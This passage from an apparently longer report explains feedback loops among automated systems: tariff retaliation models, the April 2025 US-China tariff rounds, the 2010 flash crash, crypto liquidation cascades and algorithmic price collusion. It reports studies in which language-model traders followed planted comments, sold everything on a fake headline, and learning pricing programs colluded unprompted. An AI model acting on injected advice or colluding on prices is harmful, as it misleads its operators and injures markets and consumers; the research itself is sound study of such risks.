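Officials in A could estimate the loop gain from published tariffs, without seeing B's code, by dividing any rise in A's tariff by the one before it, much as Eisen did with the book prices. If B responds at 1.8, A's tariff will rise by 14 points on the first trip round the loop, 12.6 on the second and 11.3 on the third, which gives a gain of about 0.9. If B responds at 2.2, the rises will be 16, 17.6 and 19.4, which gives a gain of about 1.1. The method needs at least two full trips round the loop, and it works only while both rules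 stay fixed.

### More than two states

A group of states can be unstable even when every pair within it is stable. Suppose three states each charge one tariff on all imports and add 0.6 points for every point that each of the others adds. Any two of them alone would have a loop gain of 0.36 and settle quickly. But when all three respond to one another, a one-point rise by every state leads each to add 0.6 points for each of the other two, or 1.2 points in total, so the disturbance grows by a fifth each round.

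To test whether a group of states is stable, mathematicians put the response rates in a table called a response matrix, whose rows show how strongly each state reacts to each of the others. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the most self-reinforcing combination of tariff rises grows each round. The group settles if this factor is below 1 and runs away if it is above 1. With two states, the eigenvalue crosses 1 exactly when the loop gain does. With n identical states that respond to one another at rate r, it equals (n − 1) × r, so twenty such states would be stable only if each added less than about five points for every hundred that another charged.

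The number of relationships to check also grows quickly. Among n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two states form one pair and twenty form 190. Chiodo and Müller find the same formula somewhat encouraging, because if regulators bring half of the interacting systems under control, only about a quarter of the interactions are between uncontrolled systems. They propose public registers of high-impact systems, perhaps starting with those that governments run, and licences for the people who build and deploy them. Registers would help investigators find the pairs, but as the three-state example shows, checking every pair would not establish that the whole group was stable.

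Twenty states all reacting to each other is an extreme assumption. But even if each state set a separate tariff for each partner and responded only to that partner, trade would still connect the pairs, because goods that one country shuts out go elsewhere. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates this connection, using language models to negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets on behalf of six countries. When an importer grants one supplier 30 per cent of its market for a product, the program divides the remaining 70 per cent among the other suppliers in proportion to their previous shares. A concession to one supplier therefore reduces the others' shares, which gives them a reason to revise their own demands at the next negotiation. Kong and colleagues chose the economic coefficients themselves rather than estimating them from trade data, so the simulation shows how the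 mechanism works but not how strong it is.

### Delays, thresholds and learning

A delay affects how much time people have to react, but not whether two retaliating tariffs settle. If B takes a month to respond instead of a day, each trip still multiplies the disturbance by the same gain. At a gain of 1.21, the gap between the tariffs and their resting point doubles in under four trips. That takes nearly four months if each trip takes a month, and less than half a second if systems complete ten trips a second.

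Delays are more dangerous when a system is correcting something. Suppose imports of steel are 10 units above a government's target, and each month its software adjusts the duty enough to remove 1.2 times the gap in its data. With current data, the gap goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4 and soon vanishes. If the data are a month old, the gap goes 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, and the swings keep growing because the software is correcting a gap that has already changed.

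Late information also makes it harder to learn which decision caused which result. In the TradeWar simulation, countries negotiate once every four quarters and see the results of a deal only after goods have moved. By then, other deals and outside shocks have affected the same figures. Real trade ministries have a similar problem.

A threshold can hide an unstable loop. If B ignores A's tariff until it passes 20 per cent, then raises its own by two points for each further point, B's response rate is zero below the threshold and 2 above it. Years of small disputes would suggest that B does not retaliate. A maximum ends the growth, because a system's response rate falls to zero once it reaches the highest tariff its government allows, though tariffs may be very damaging by then.

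Systems that learn can change their own response rates. For example, two systems might start at 0.8 and each add 0.05 to its rate after every round because stronger responses seem to bring concessions. After the fifth increase, both rates and the loop gain would exceed 1, although nobody had edited either program. A system might equally learn to respond less strongly.

Some evidence from simulation suggests that useful learning can change how a system behaves without visibly changing its underlying model. One agent that Kong and colleagues tested kept records of past deals, profiles of its opponents and lessons from results, while its language model stayed fixed. Over 20 successive runs, its score for the health of the economy rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that could not carry lessons from one run to the next reached 65.2.

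When several parties learn at once, they also lose guarantees that hold for a single learner. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Q-learning, a standard method, will find the best strategy for a single learner under modest conditions, but it can cycle through strategies without settling on one when several learners use it against each other. The survey also describes games in which a small change in how much the learners experiment abruptly alters the number of stable outcomes. Another example is Galla and Farmer's chaotic games, which people could not forecast even when they knew both rules. Most of this research concerns small, abstract games. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

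### The tariff rounds of April 2025

The United States and China went through a loop of this kind in nine days. It began on 2 April 2025, when the United States announced "reciprocal" tariffs that added 34 percentage points to the duty on Chinese goods.

| Announced | Government | New rate | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | United States | 34% | 34 |
| 4 April | China | 34% | 34 |
| 8 April | United States | 84% | 50 |
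| 9 April | China | 84% | 50 |
| 9 April | United States | 125% | 41 |
| 11 April | China | 125% | 41 |

These rates came on top of earlier duties. RTHK reported in *China raises tariffs on US goods to 125pc* (2025) that the total American rate reached 145 per cent. China's total rate reached 140 per cent on some goods, including coal and wheat, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

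The American side had a written response rule that left the decision to a person. The order of 2 April stated that if a trading partner retaliated, the president "may further modify" the tariff schedule. President Trump used that power on 8 April, in *Amendment to Reciprocal Tariffs and Updated Duties as Applied to Low-Value Imports* (Federal Register, 2025), and again the next day, in *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (Federal Register, 2025). The second order shows how much discretion the clause allowed. It raised the rate on China and, for 90 days, suspended the higher country-specific rates on other partners, leaving them at 10 per cent. Trump's stated reason was that more than 75 partners had approached the United States to talk.

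China matched each American increase exactly, so its response rate was 1. The United States answered China's 34-point increase with one of 50 points, a rate of about 1.5, and China's next increase of 50 points with one of 41, a rate of about 0.8. The loop gain, which is the product of the two countries' rates, was therefore above 1 in the first round and below 1 in the second. Two rounds are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the American rate was not fixed.

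China then said it would stop matching American increases. On 11 April, the Customs Tariff Commission of the State Council set the 125 per cent rate in its *关于调整对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施的公告* (2025) and said it would ignore any further increases, because American goods could no longer find buyers in China at that level. Caixin's *Trade War Monitor, April 11* (2025) interpreted this as the end of tit-for-tat tariff rises. In the model, China had set its response rate to zero, which makes the loop gain zero whatever the other side does.

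One government could thus end the growth by itself, as profnath did and as Chiodo and Müller argue is generally true of collisions, but lowering the tariffs required both governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in Geneva for two days in May. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side removed the 91 points it had added after the first round, suspended 24 of the original 34 points for 90 days, and kept the remaining 10. Together, these changes made up the 115-point cut that Bessent announced, as RTHK's *China, US agree to 90-day tariff pause* (2025) reported. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended the suspension by another 90 days in August. In November, China extended its suspension for a year through the Customs Tariff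 Commission of the State Council's *国务院关税税则委员会关于调整对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施的公告* (2025).

People conducted this exchange, and they did so quickly. The United States raised its tariffs on 9 April, the same day as the Chinese increase it was answering. People also ended the exchange, because they judged that another round would be pointless. Programmers could build that judgment into an automated tariff system as a maximum rate, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand.

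### What the linear model leaves out

The model's greatest omission is that governments can change their rules. It holds each response rate constant, which is why a gain above 1 leads to tariffs of 640 per cent and beyond. Real governments watch prices, hear from exporters and reconsider, so the model is a poor forecast of what two governments would do. It is a reasonable description of what two automated programs would do until someone intervened.

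It also does not account for the fact that doubling a tariff changes little once it has stopped nearly all trade in a product. This limits the direct damage from a runaway tariff, though the damage may already be severe by then.

A third simplification is that each state has only one instrument. In April 2025 the United States also raised its duty on low-value parcels from China, first from 30 to 90 per cent and then to 120 per cent, and China took non-tariff countermeasures that it later agreed in Geneva to suspend or remove. A cap on tariffs alone might have led the two states to retaliate through export licences or inspections instead.

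In the model, A also responds to cuts and rises in the same way. If B lowered its tariff by ten points, A would automatically lower its own, so a mistaken increase would fade whenever the gain was below 1. If the system matched rises automatically but needed an official's approval for cuts, every mistaken increase would stay in place until people negotiated it away. Governments might well choose this arrangement, because a cut looks like a concession and a rise looks like a defence.

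Finally, the rules in the model have no purpose, while a government may adopt automatic retaliation in order to deter. If A knows that B's system will add two points for every one of A's, A may never make the first move, and a response rate that would be explosive in use might keep tariffs low. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats such commitments as useful and dangerous at once. An AI agent that cannot back down makes a promise or threat more believable, but it can also enable extortion and leave people with no way out when a threat fails. Deterrence also depends on the other side knowing the rule and reading the situation correctly. (Bargaining can fail for other reasons even when both sides are rational.)

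Whether the ability to change rules protects states therefore depends on how fast the loop runs and how firmly a government has bound itself to follow them. Tariffs are relatively slow. The American orders of 8 and 9 April 2025 each took effect at 12:01 a.m. the day after the president signed them, and goods can spend weeks at sea, so a tariff loop is unlikely to run ten times a second. Software can hold a payment or a shipment much faster, so a loop of sanctions screening and customs holds would give officials less time to reconsider.

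### When many systems react to the same signal

Automatic responses can also do harm without a feedback loop, if enough of them happen at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this correlated decision-making at scale. Many agents act on a common signal and make the same decision at the same time, without communicating. Chiodo and Müller give the example of electricity companies that each calculate the cheapest time to switch on their customers' devices. If they all choose two in the morning, the surge could destabilise the grid.

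Something similar could happen in trade. Suppose an exporter sends 10 units of steel to each of ten countries. One country closes its market, and the exporter divides those 10 units evenly among the other nine, raising imports in each by 11 per cent. If all nine have software that imposes an emergency duty once imports rise by 10 per cent, they will all impose it together, even though each system is working as its government intended. If the threshold were 12 per cent, none would impose the duty.

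Similar software makes such coincidences more likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the problem could become much worse if a few advanced models make the decisions for many seemingly different agents. Reid and colleagues expect organisations that deal with each other to use the same few commercial providers, often without knowing it. Rival states might be less exposed to this than firms, since the United States and China have reasons to avoid each other's models, but that doesn't protect allies that buy the same customs software.

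Correlated decisions can also start a loop. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which consumers' agents all switch to the cheapest insurer. The rush leads that insurer to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next one, which does the same. They call this kind of case destabilising dynamics, where the combined actions of many agents disrupt their shared environment and its reaction can prompt another round. Market crashes are the best-documented example. Outside finance, the evidence for such loops is mostly scenarios like the insurance market. Darius and colleagues include herding by trading agents in their own scenario of an electricity grid, but they caution that systemic risks depend on their setting and that the structure of a financial collapse probably won't recur elsewhere.

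Reid and colleagues propose compulsory delays between a decision and its effect, monitoring of the whole population of agents, and circuit breakers that slow or halt activity when too many agents move together. A delay would give officials time to change a rule, though it would not stabilize an unstable tariff loop. All three remedies require somebody with authority over the shared environment. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone on it, but no operator has authority over two rival governments, so they would have to agree on any common halt in advance or each build one into its own system.

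## What flash crashes show about interacting machines

Financial markets provide the best record of what happens when automated systems respond to one another quickly, because programs have traded there for decades and exchanges log the programs' activity. The best-studied accident is the American flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

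The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to protect against a fall. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago. The US regulators for shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, final version 2017) used CFTC records that identify the accounts behind every E-mini trade.

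The market was already weak that afternoon. In the morning, orders to buy about 100,000 contracts were waiting on the exchange. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, fewer than 50,000 remained, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. People decided on the sale, but a program carried it out. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's total trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

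Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much. These programs soon sold what they had bought, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, according to the regulators' joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, which the fund's program used to set its sales. The program could not distinguish real demand from contracts changing hands repeatedly. If each contract it sold had led to 12 contracts of trading in the next minute, it would have sold another 1.08 in response, a loop gain just above 1. The figure of 12 is only illustrative, because much of the volume had other sources.

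By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts. An automatic safeguard at CME then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange matched none of them until it reopened with an auction. The price steadied and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

The worst disruption in individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had stopped doing so. They told Berman's team that prices had moved so fast that they hit their own limits on risk and losses, and that staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade if the data were wrong, and did not necessarily want to even if the data were right. Shares in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company,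 fell 36 per cent, then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes.

With so few buyers left, some sell orders met only placeholder bids of a cent or less. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. The stock exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed, but CME Group cancelled none of its futures trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to where it had started.

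### The dispute over the cause

According to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the first official account of the crash came out after 12 days and the second on 30 September. The first contained facts and lines of inquiry but, as Berman put it, "no real explanations". The second attributed the crash to the fund's large automated sale in a thin market and the buyers' withdrawal that followed.

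The next day, CME Group (2010) disputed the emphasis on the sale. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. The fund was hedging a genuine investment, and the market was already falling. But these percentages can understate the sale's effect, because much of the volume came from traders passing on contracts they did not want to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who buy and sell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them over the four days studied. The fund's order was over twelve times as large, so other buyers were needed, and they did not arrive in time.

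The timing is also a difficulty, because the fund sold about half its contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising. Berman answered that the order worked indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. This is plausible, but it means nobody can establish the order's effect by matching each sale to a fall in the price.

Accounts of the fast traders' role also changed. In the 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at a given price before slower traders could. In the final version, they stressed that the fast traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. The two conclusions are compatible, because programs could add to a fall while trading exactly as they did on any other day. A firm that had tested its program on ordinary days would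 therefore have seen nothing wrong.

Nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it. According to the complaint, Sarao used a program that typically placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each one price step from the next. He placed these orders intending to cancel them, a practice called spoofing, and they made other traders think many people wanted to sell. On the day of the crash, the program changed or replaced orders worth about $200 million more than 19,000 times. In a settlement with the CFTC in November 2016, Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance of orders that day and agreed to pay over $38 million. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

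Sarao's orders may have weakened the market, but they do not explain the crash well on their own. He had used the same method on many other days when no crash occurred, and the criminal complaint against him indicates that he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

A third group of explanations, several of them listed by Kirilenko and colleagues, blames the structure of the market. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and an investment fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, so buyers in one market no longer supported the other. Madhavan found that prices were most absurd in funds whose trading was spread across many venues. Researchers even disagreed about what kind of orders the fund's selling program had sent. Nanex, a data firm, argued that all of them stayed in the market until a buyer accepted them, but Menkveld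 and Yueshen found that half were orders to sell immediately at the best available price.

These explanations can all be partly true. A thin market, fake sell orders, a large real sale and programs that withdrew under stress could each have been necessary for the crash. Trading records show the order of events, but they cannot show what would have happened without one of these factors.

The crash therefore passes only some of the tests for human understanding. Nobody predicted it. Investigators later explained in some detail how it unfolded, but after seven years experts still disagreed about how much each cause mattered. Traders did not understand what was happening at the time, and the step that helped stop the fall in the E-mini was automatic.

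Even explaining the crash depended on favourable conditions. The CFTC gathered the E-mini data in a few weeks because one exchange held them all. The SEC needed a dedicated team and three months to combine records from the many venues that trade shares. Industry experts warned it that nobody could reconstruct events to the millisecond, so it worked minute by minute. Outside researchers could do less, since the E-mini data are confidential and the CFTC closed academic access after the first results appeared. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues warned that others were unlikely ever to check their findings independently.

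### Other accidents

Some trading accidents have causes other than machines reacting to each other. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held old code, which the new system's signals switched on by mistake. In 45 minutes the old code turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm. Engineers tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which spread the fault to them. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. Investigators could explain the accident fully because a single firm's error caused it.

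On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which moves in the opposite direction to their price, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes. Five American agencies examined detailed trading records and reported nine months later that they had found no single cause.

The British pound fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, then recovered much of the loss within minutes. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements also found no single cause. Few people were trading at that hour, and the committee thought that an automatic pause in pound futures at CME may have made matters worse, because some programs relied on futures prices and stopped trading without them. A pause had helped in 2010, in a market where all trading took place on one venue. Currencies trade on many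 venues, so the pause in 2016 may have driven buyers out of the others.

Much smaller jumps are common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. They counted each case in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. They inferred that crowds of competing programs dominate the market at speeds too fast for people to react.

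Later work has weakened that inference. Braun and colleagues found in a 2018 study that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of such events. One trader who sells more than the waiting buyers want can push a price down several steps almost instantly, without any other machine responding. Golub, Keane and Poon similarly blamed orders that sweep through several venues at once, and the rules that encourage such orders. The count shows that prices can move faster than people can react, but it doesn't measure how often machines set off feedback loops.

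### When tariff news moved the machines

Trade policy has also set off fast market movements. On the morning of 7 April 2025, five days after President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs, accounts on the social network X falsely reported that White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. CNBC repeated the report, and the S&P 500 went from a loss of more than 4 per cent to a gain of more than 3 per cent. The index fell back after the White House called the story fake. Two days later, Trump announced a pause almost identical to the one in the false report.

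People wrote the headline, broadcast it and denied it. Trading programs that scan the news almost certainly made some of the purchases, but public records do not show how many. The reversal may also have affected cryptocurrencies. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), a study of seven crashes in those markets, puts the worst hour that day at 10:17 to 11:17 New York time. That hour began at about the height of the false report, though the study attributes the crash to the tariffs in general.

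The sequence of events in October 2025 is clearer. China announced wider export controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronics, and on 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Many cryptocurrency traders were holding "perpetual futures", contracts that let them bet on a price with mostly borrowed money. A trader who puts up $10 for a $100 position loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10 per cent. Before that happens, once the stake has shrunk to a set minimum, the exchange's software closes the position by selling it. That sale can lower the price further and trigger forced sales of other traders' positions.

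Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of such positions in 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* puts the start of the cascade at 4:50 p.m. in New York. Twenty-six minutes later, one of the exchanges, Hyperliquid, began automatically closing the positions of winning traders too, which its software does when forced sales cannot cover the losers' debts. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day, most within five minutes.

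People in two governments took the first steps, a day apart, and exchange software carried out the forced sales within minutes. Traders also chose to sell, both by hand and through their programs, and the records of forced sales do not distinguish between the two.

The price gave no useful warning of the October crash. Systems close to a tipping point often take longer to settle after small disturbances, but *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) found this sign in the price before the crash in only 4 of 39 versions of its test. In the study's data, forced sales by traders who had bet on rising prices rose from about $130 million on 9 October to $1.05 billion the next day.

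*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* describes the October chain as "subcritical", meaning that each forced sale set off fewer than one further sale on average. The loop gain was below 1, so the chain was bound to die out by itself. It still did enormous damage because the initial shock was large and many traders had borrowed heavily. The United States dropped the threatened tariff after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, but the traders did not get their positions back.

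### AI agents in markets

The programs in most of these accidents followed fairly simple rules. Language models can read a news story and estimate its effect on a price, which could make crashes more or less likely.

Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial surveillance, writes in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) that faulty code may become a less important cause of crashes, and that the greater danger may be many AI systems responding to the same news at once. His evidence from real markets for this forecast is that some AI-based funds adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones, which can amplify price swings. He also writes that AI's effect on trading has so far been "evolutionary rather than disruptive", and that in calm conditions it can make trading cheaper and prices more accurate.

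In his speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) worried about automated trading spreading to markets without a central exchange, where circuit breakers and similar safeguards may work less well. The fall of the pound in 2016 suggests he has reason to worry.

Most of the more specific evidence comes from simulation. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured what each did beyond correcting an obviously wrong price. If these remaining decisions were unrelated, they would cancel out among many traders. If they are correlated, some of the error stays however many traders there are:

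variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ².

N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's error and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Adding more models could therefore remove at most about half of the variance.

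More capable models agreed more closely with each other. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, although a comparison of only 21 pairs could have missed a modest effect. If the result holds more widely, two rival states would not make their systems independent just by buying from different suppliers.

Ross and colleagues then let models from Anthropic and Google trade in a simulated market. With accurate information, prices came closer to the asset's true value as the models' share of trading rose. Next, they showed every model eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When models did all the trading, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow bad advice. Real traders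 would also see conflicting reports.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested a case closer to the false headline of April 2025 by showing a fake headline to three language models, one each from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. All three sold everything they held. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved the same way, one headline caused a crash in every run. Without a headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell turned a 9.2 per cent crash, the size of the one in 2010, into a 17.3 per cent crash.

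None of the 300 headline runs triggered the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks. Two other safeguards prevented the extra damage: a switch that froze orders without input from the language model, and fixed loss limits outside the model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described such a switch. Their simulation is severe, since every agent sells its whole holding in one order and all the orders arrive together. But such agents are no longer rare. Wang and Saxena report that by September 2026, agents were trading more than 150,000 accounts at Robinhood, an American brokerage.

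The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes more encouraging experiments at the Federal Reserve, in which language models copied other traders less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. These results are consistent with Ross and colleagues, because agents that ignore each other can still do the same thing at the same time if they read the same news in the same way. The survey found no study that measures herding among AI agents in live trading, and none that records coordination between firms in a real market.

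In theory, gradual change can also cause sudden disruption. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) models a market in which more and more money goes to agents that follow price trends. The firms that normally stand ready to trade continue up to a point, then withdraw suddenly. They return only after trend-following has fallen well below the level that drove them out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues mathematically that many agents built on one model share a risk that adding more of them cannot reduce. Neither result shows how close any real market is to a sudden disruption of this kind.

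### How far the comparison with states holds

A dispute between two governments differs from a stock market in ways that matter for both explaining a crash and stopping it.

CME could stop the fall in the E-mini because every trade passed through its computers. No single system handles every trade policy measure. A government can raise a tariff through one office, refuse a licence through another and leave private banks to block payments. A halt in one channel might push the dispute into the others, so the pound's fall is a better comparison here than the crash of 2010.

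Two American regulators investigated the 2010 flash crash, but both answered to the same government and could demand records from every trader. No authority has similar power over both the United States and China. The World Trade Organization can judge whether a tariff breaks its rules, but its appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019. It also cannot seize a customs agency's software logs or order an immediate pause.

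Tariff exchanges are easier to reconstruct than market crashes. Governments publish each tariff change with a date and usually a reason, so anyone can trace the six steps of April 2025. The flash crash was harder to reconstruct because 15,422 accounts traded the E-mini that day. But governments do not publish cargo risk scores, most licence decisions or the reasons a bank's software stopped a payment. If rival states' systems for making these decisions reacted to each other, each state would have only its own half of the record. The CFTC took five years to charge Sarao, which suggests that even one authority with good records can take a long time to identify a contributor to a crash.

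Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades by the day after the flash crash. Governments can sometimes undo a tariff too, as with the American refunds of emergency duties. But a refund goes to the importer who paid the duty, and doesn't help a foreign factory that lost its orders or a shop that raised its prices and lost customers. Market trades can't always be undone either, as Knight and the cryptocurrency traders found.

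After the pause in 2010, anyone who thought shares were underpriced could make money by buying them, which helped prices rebound. Nobody earns a profit by pushing a tariff back to its earlier level, and although exporters can lobby for a cut, only a government can make one. The E-mini recovered in 23 minutes, while the American and Chinese tariffs of more than 100 per cent lasted a month and came down only after negotiations.

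Trade policy has no common venue or regulator. Full records exist only for public measures, and states can reverse mistakes only slowly and in part. A runaway exchange between states might therefore be less dramatic than a flash crash but harder to end and repair.

States are safer in another respect, because a government can end a round of retaliation by withdrawing from it. China did this in April 2025 when it announced that it would ignore further American tariff increases. A trader who withdraws from a falling market leaves one fewer buyer, and the price may fall further. Doing nothing is therefore a safe default for a tariff system that receives strange data, though it was a harmful one for the firms that stopped buying shares in 2010.

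Tariffs are also slow enough to give people time to use that default. Officials have only a few governments to call, and they know which ones. A government that automated its tariff decisions would keep much of this protection if it waited a day before each increase and someone used that day to check.

The delay before a tariff takes effect offers less protection when the harm comes sooner. The duty threatened in October 2025 was not due to take effect until November, but Hyperliquid's software was closing winning traders' positions within half an hour of the start of the crash. Customs holds and payment screening can also take effect at once. The lessons from markets are most relevant to these parts of economic policy, where officials would have the least time to work out what was happening.

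## How pricing and trading algorithms learn to collude

Flash crashes and runaway tariffs appear in the data immediately, but collusion can keep prices steady and too high for years, and buyers may think those prices are normal. Economists have found that learning algorithms can collude even when their owners tell them only to seek profit.

### What counts as collusion

Suppose two shops would charge $25 for a kettle if they competed, but both charge $35. Their owners may have agreed on the price, forming an explicit cartel, which is illegal in most countries. The shops' wholesale costs may have risen together, leading each to raise its price independently, which is called parallel pricing. Each shop may know that it would sell more at $30 but expect the other to respond by cutting its own price. Or their pricing software may never have tried $30 properly, so both are missing out on profit.

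Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing or trading algorithms keep prices or trades away from the competitive level without being told to. Researchers disagree about whether this should include software that has just learned badly. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) defines it broadly, as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) also requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. It argues that firms would soon drop software that failed to optimise, whereas colluding software earns its owner as much as it can, given what the rival does.

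High prices alone are therefore not enough to prove collusion under the stricter definition. An investigator also has to find out what would happen if one seller cut its price.

### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues put two sellers in a simulated market and gave each a Q-learning program. Q-learning keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. After each move, the program updates one cell:

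new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the new situation)

Here α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ, a number below 1, sets how much the next period's profit counts compared with this one's. The program usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes picks at random to explore. The random choices become rarer over time.

Each seller's program chose among 15 prices, based only on the two sellers' prices in the previous period. That makes 225 situations and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 cells. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran them until neither program's highest-rated price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods, which took 850,000 periods on average at typical settings.

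They measured the result with

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0 means the sellers compete fully, and a gain of 1 means they earn as much as a single owner of both firms would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, the average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9.

Neither seller undercuts the other because it would lose more profit to retaliation than it gained. Each unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. Under the market's demand formula, with quantities scaled up by 100, each seller earns 33.75 per period at the monopoly price and 22.29 at the competitive price. A seller that cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.65 for one period earns about 41, a gain of roughly 7. If the rival then forces both prices down to the competitive level for even one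 period, that seller loses more than 11.

The programs learned to do something similar without being programmed to. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, and then both gradually raised their prices to where they had been.

Calvano and colleagues also checked whether the programs were merely playing badly. At the settings they studied most closely, both programs played the best possible reply to each other in about half of the sessions, and on average they missed only 0.2 per cent of the profit available. When they lowered δ to 0.35, too low for the threat of future punishment to deter cheating at the monopoly price, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Programs with no memory, which could not punish cheating, also priced close to the competitive level.

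### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in the signs of automated pricing. But a station might adopt software because its local market was changing. To separate the effect of the software from the effect of those changes, they used adoption by the station's headquarters, which influences whether the station adopts but depends less on local conditions.

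Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, according to a passage of the study that Harrington (2024) quotes. This pattern fits algorithmic collusion better than the explanation that the software was simply better at finding what drivers would pay, because then stations with no competitor should have gained too.

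The petrol study does not show how the programs kept margins up. Harrington notes that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widespread in Germany, and a common supplier can coordinate its customers in ways that separate programs could not. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers on the petrol study, discusses this kind of collusion among the adopters of one product. Another possibility is that the programs responded to each other so quickly that undercutting was no longer profitable, even if they had not learned to punish it.

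### When a fast rule raises prices by itself

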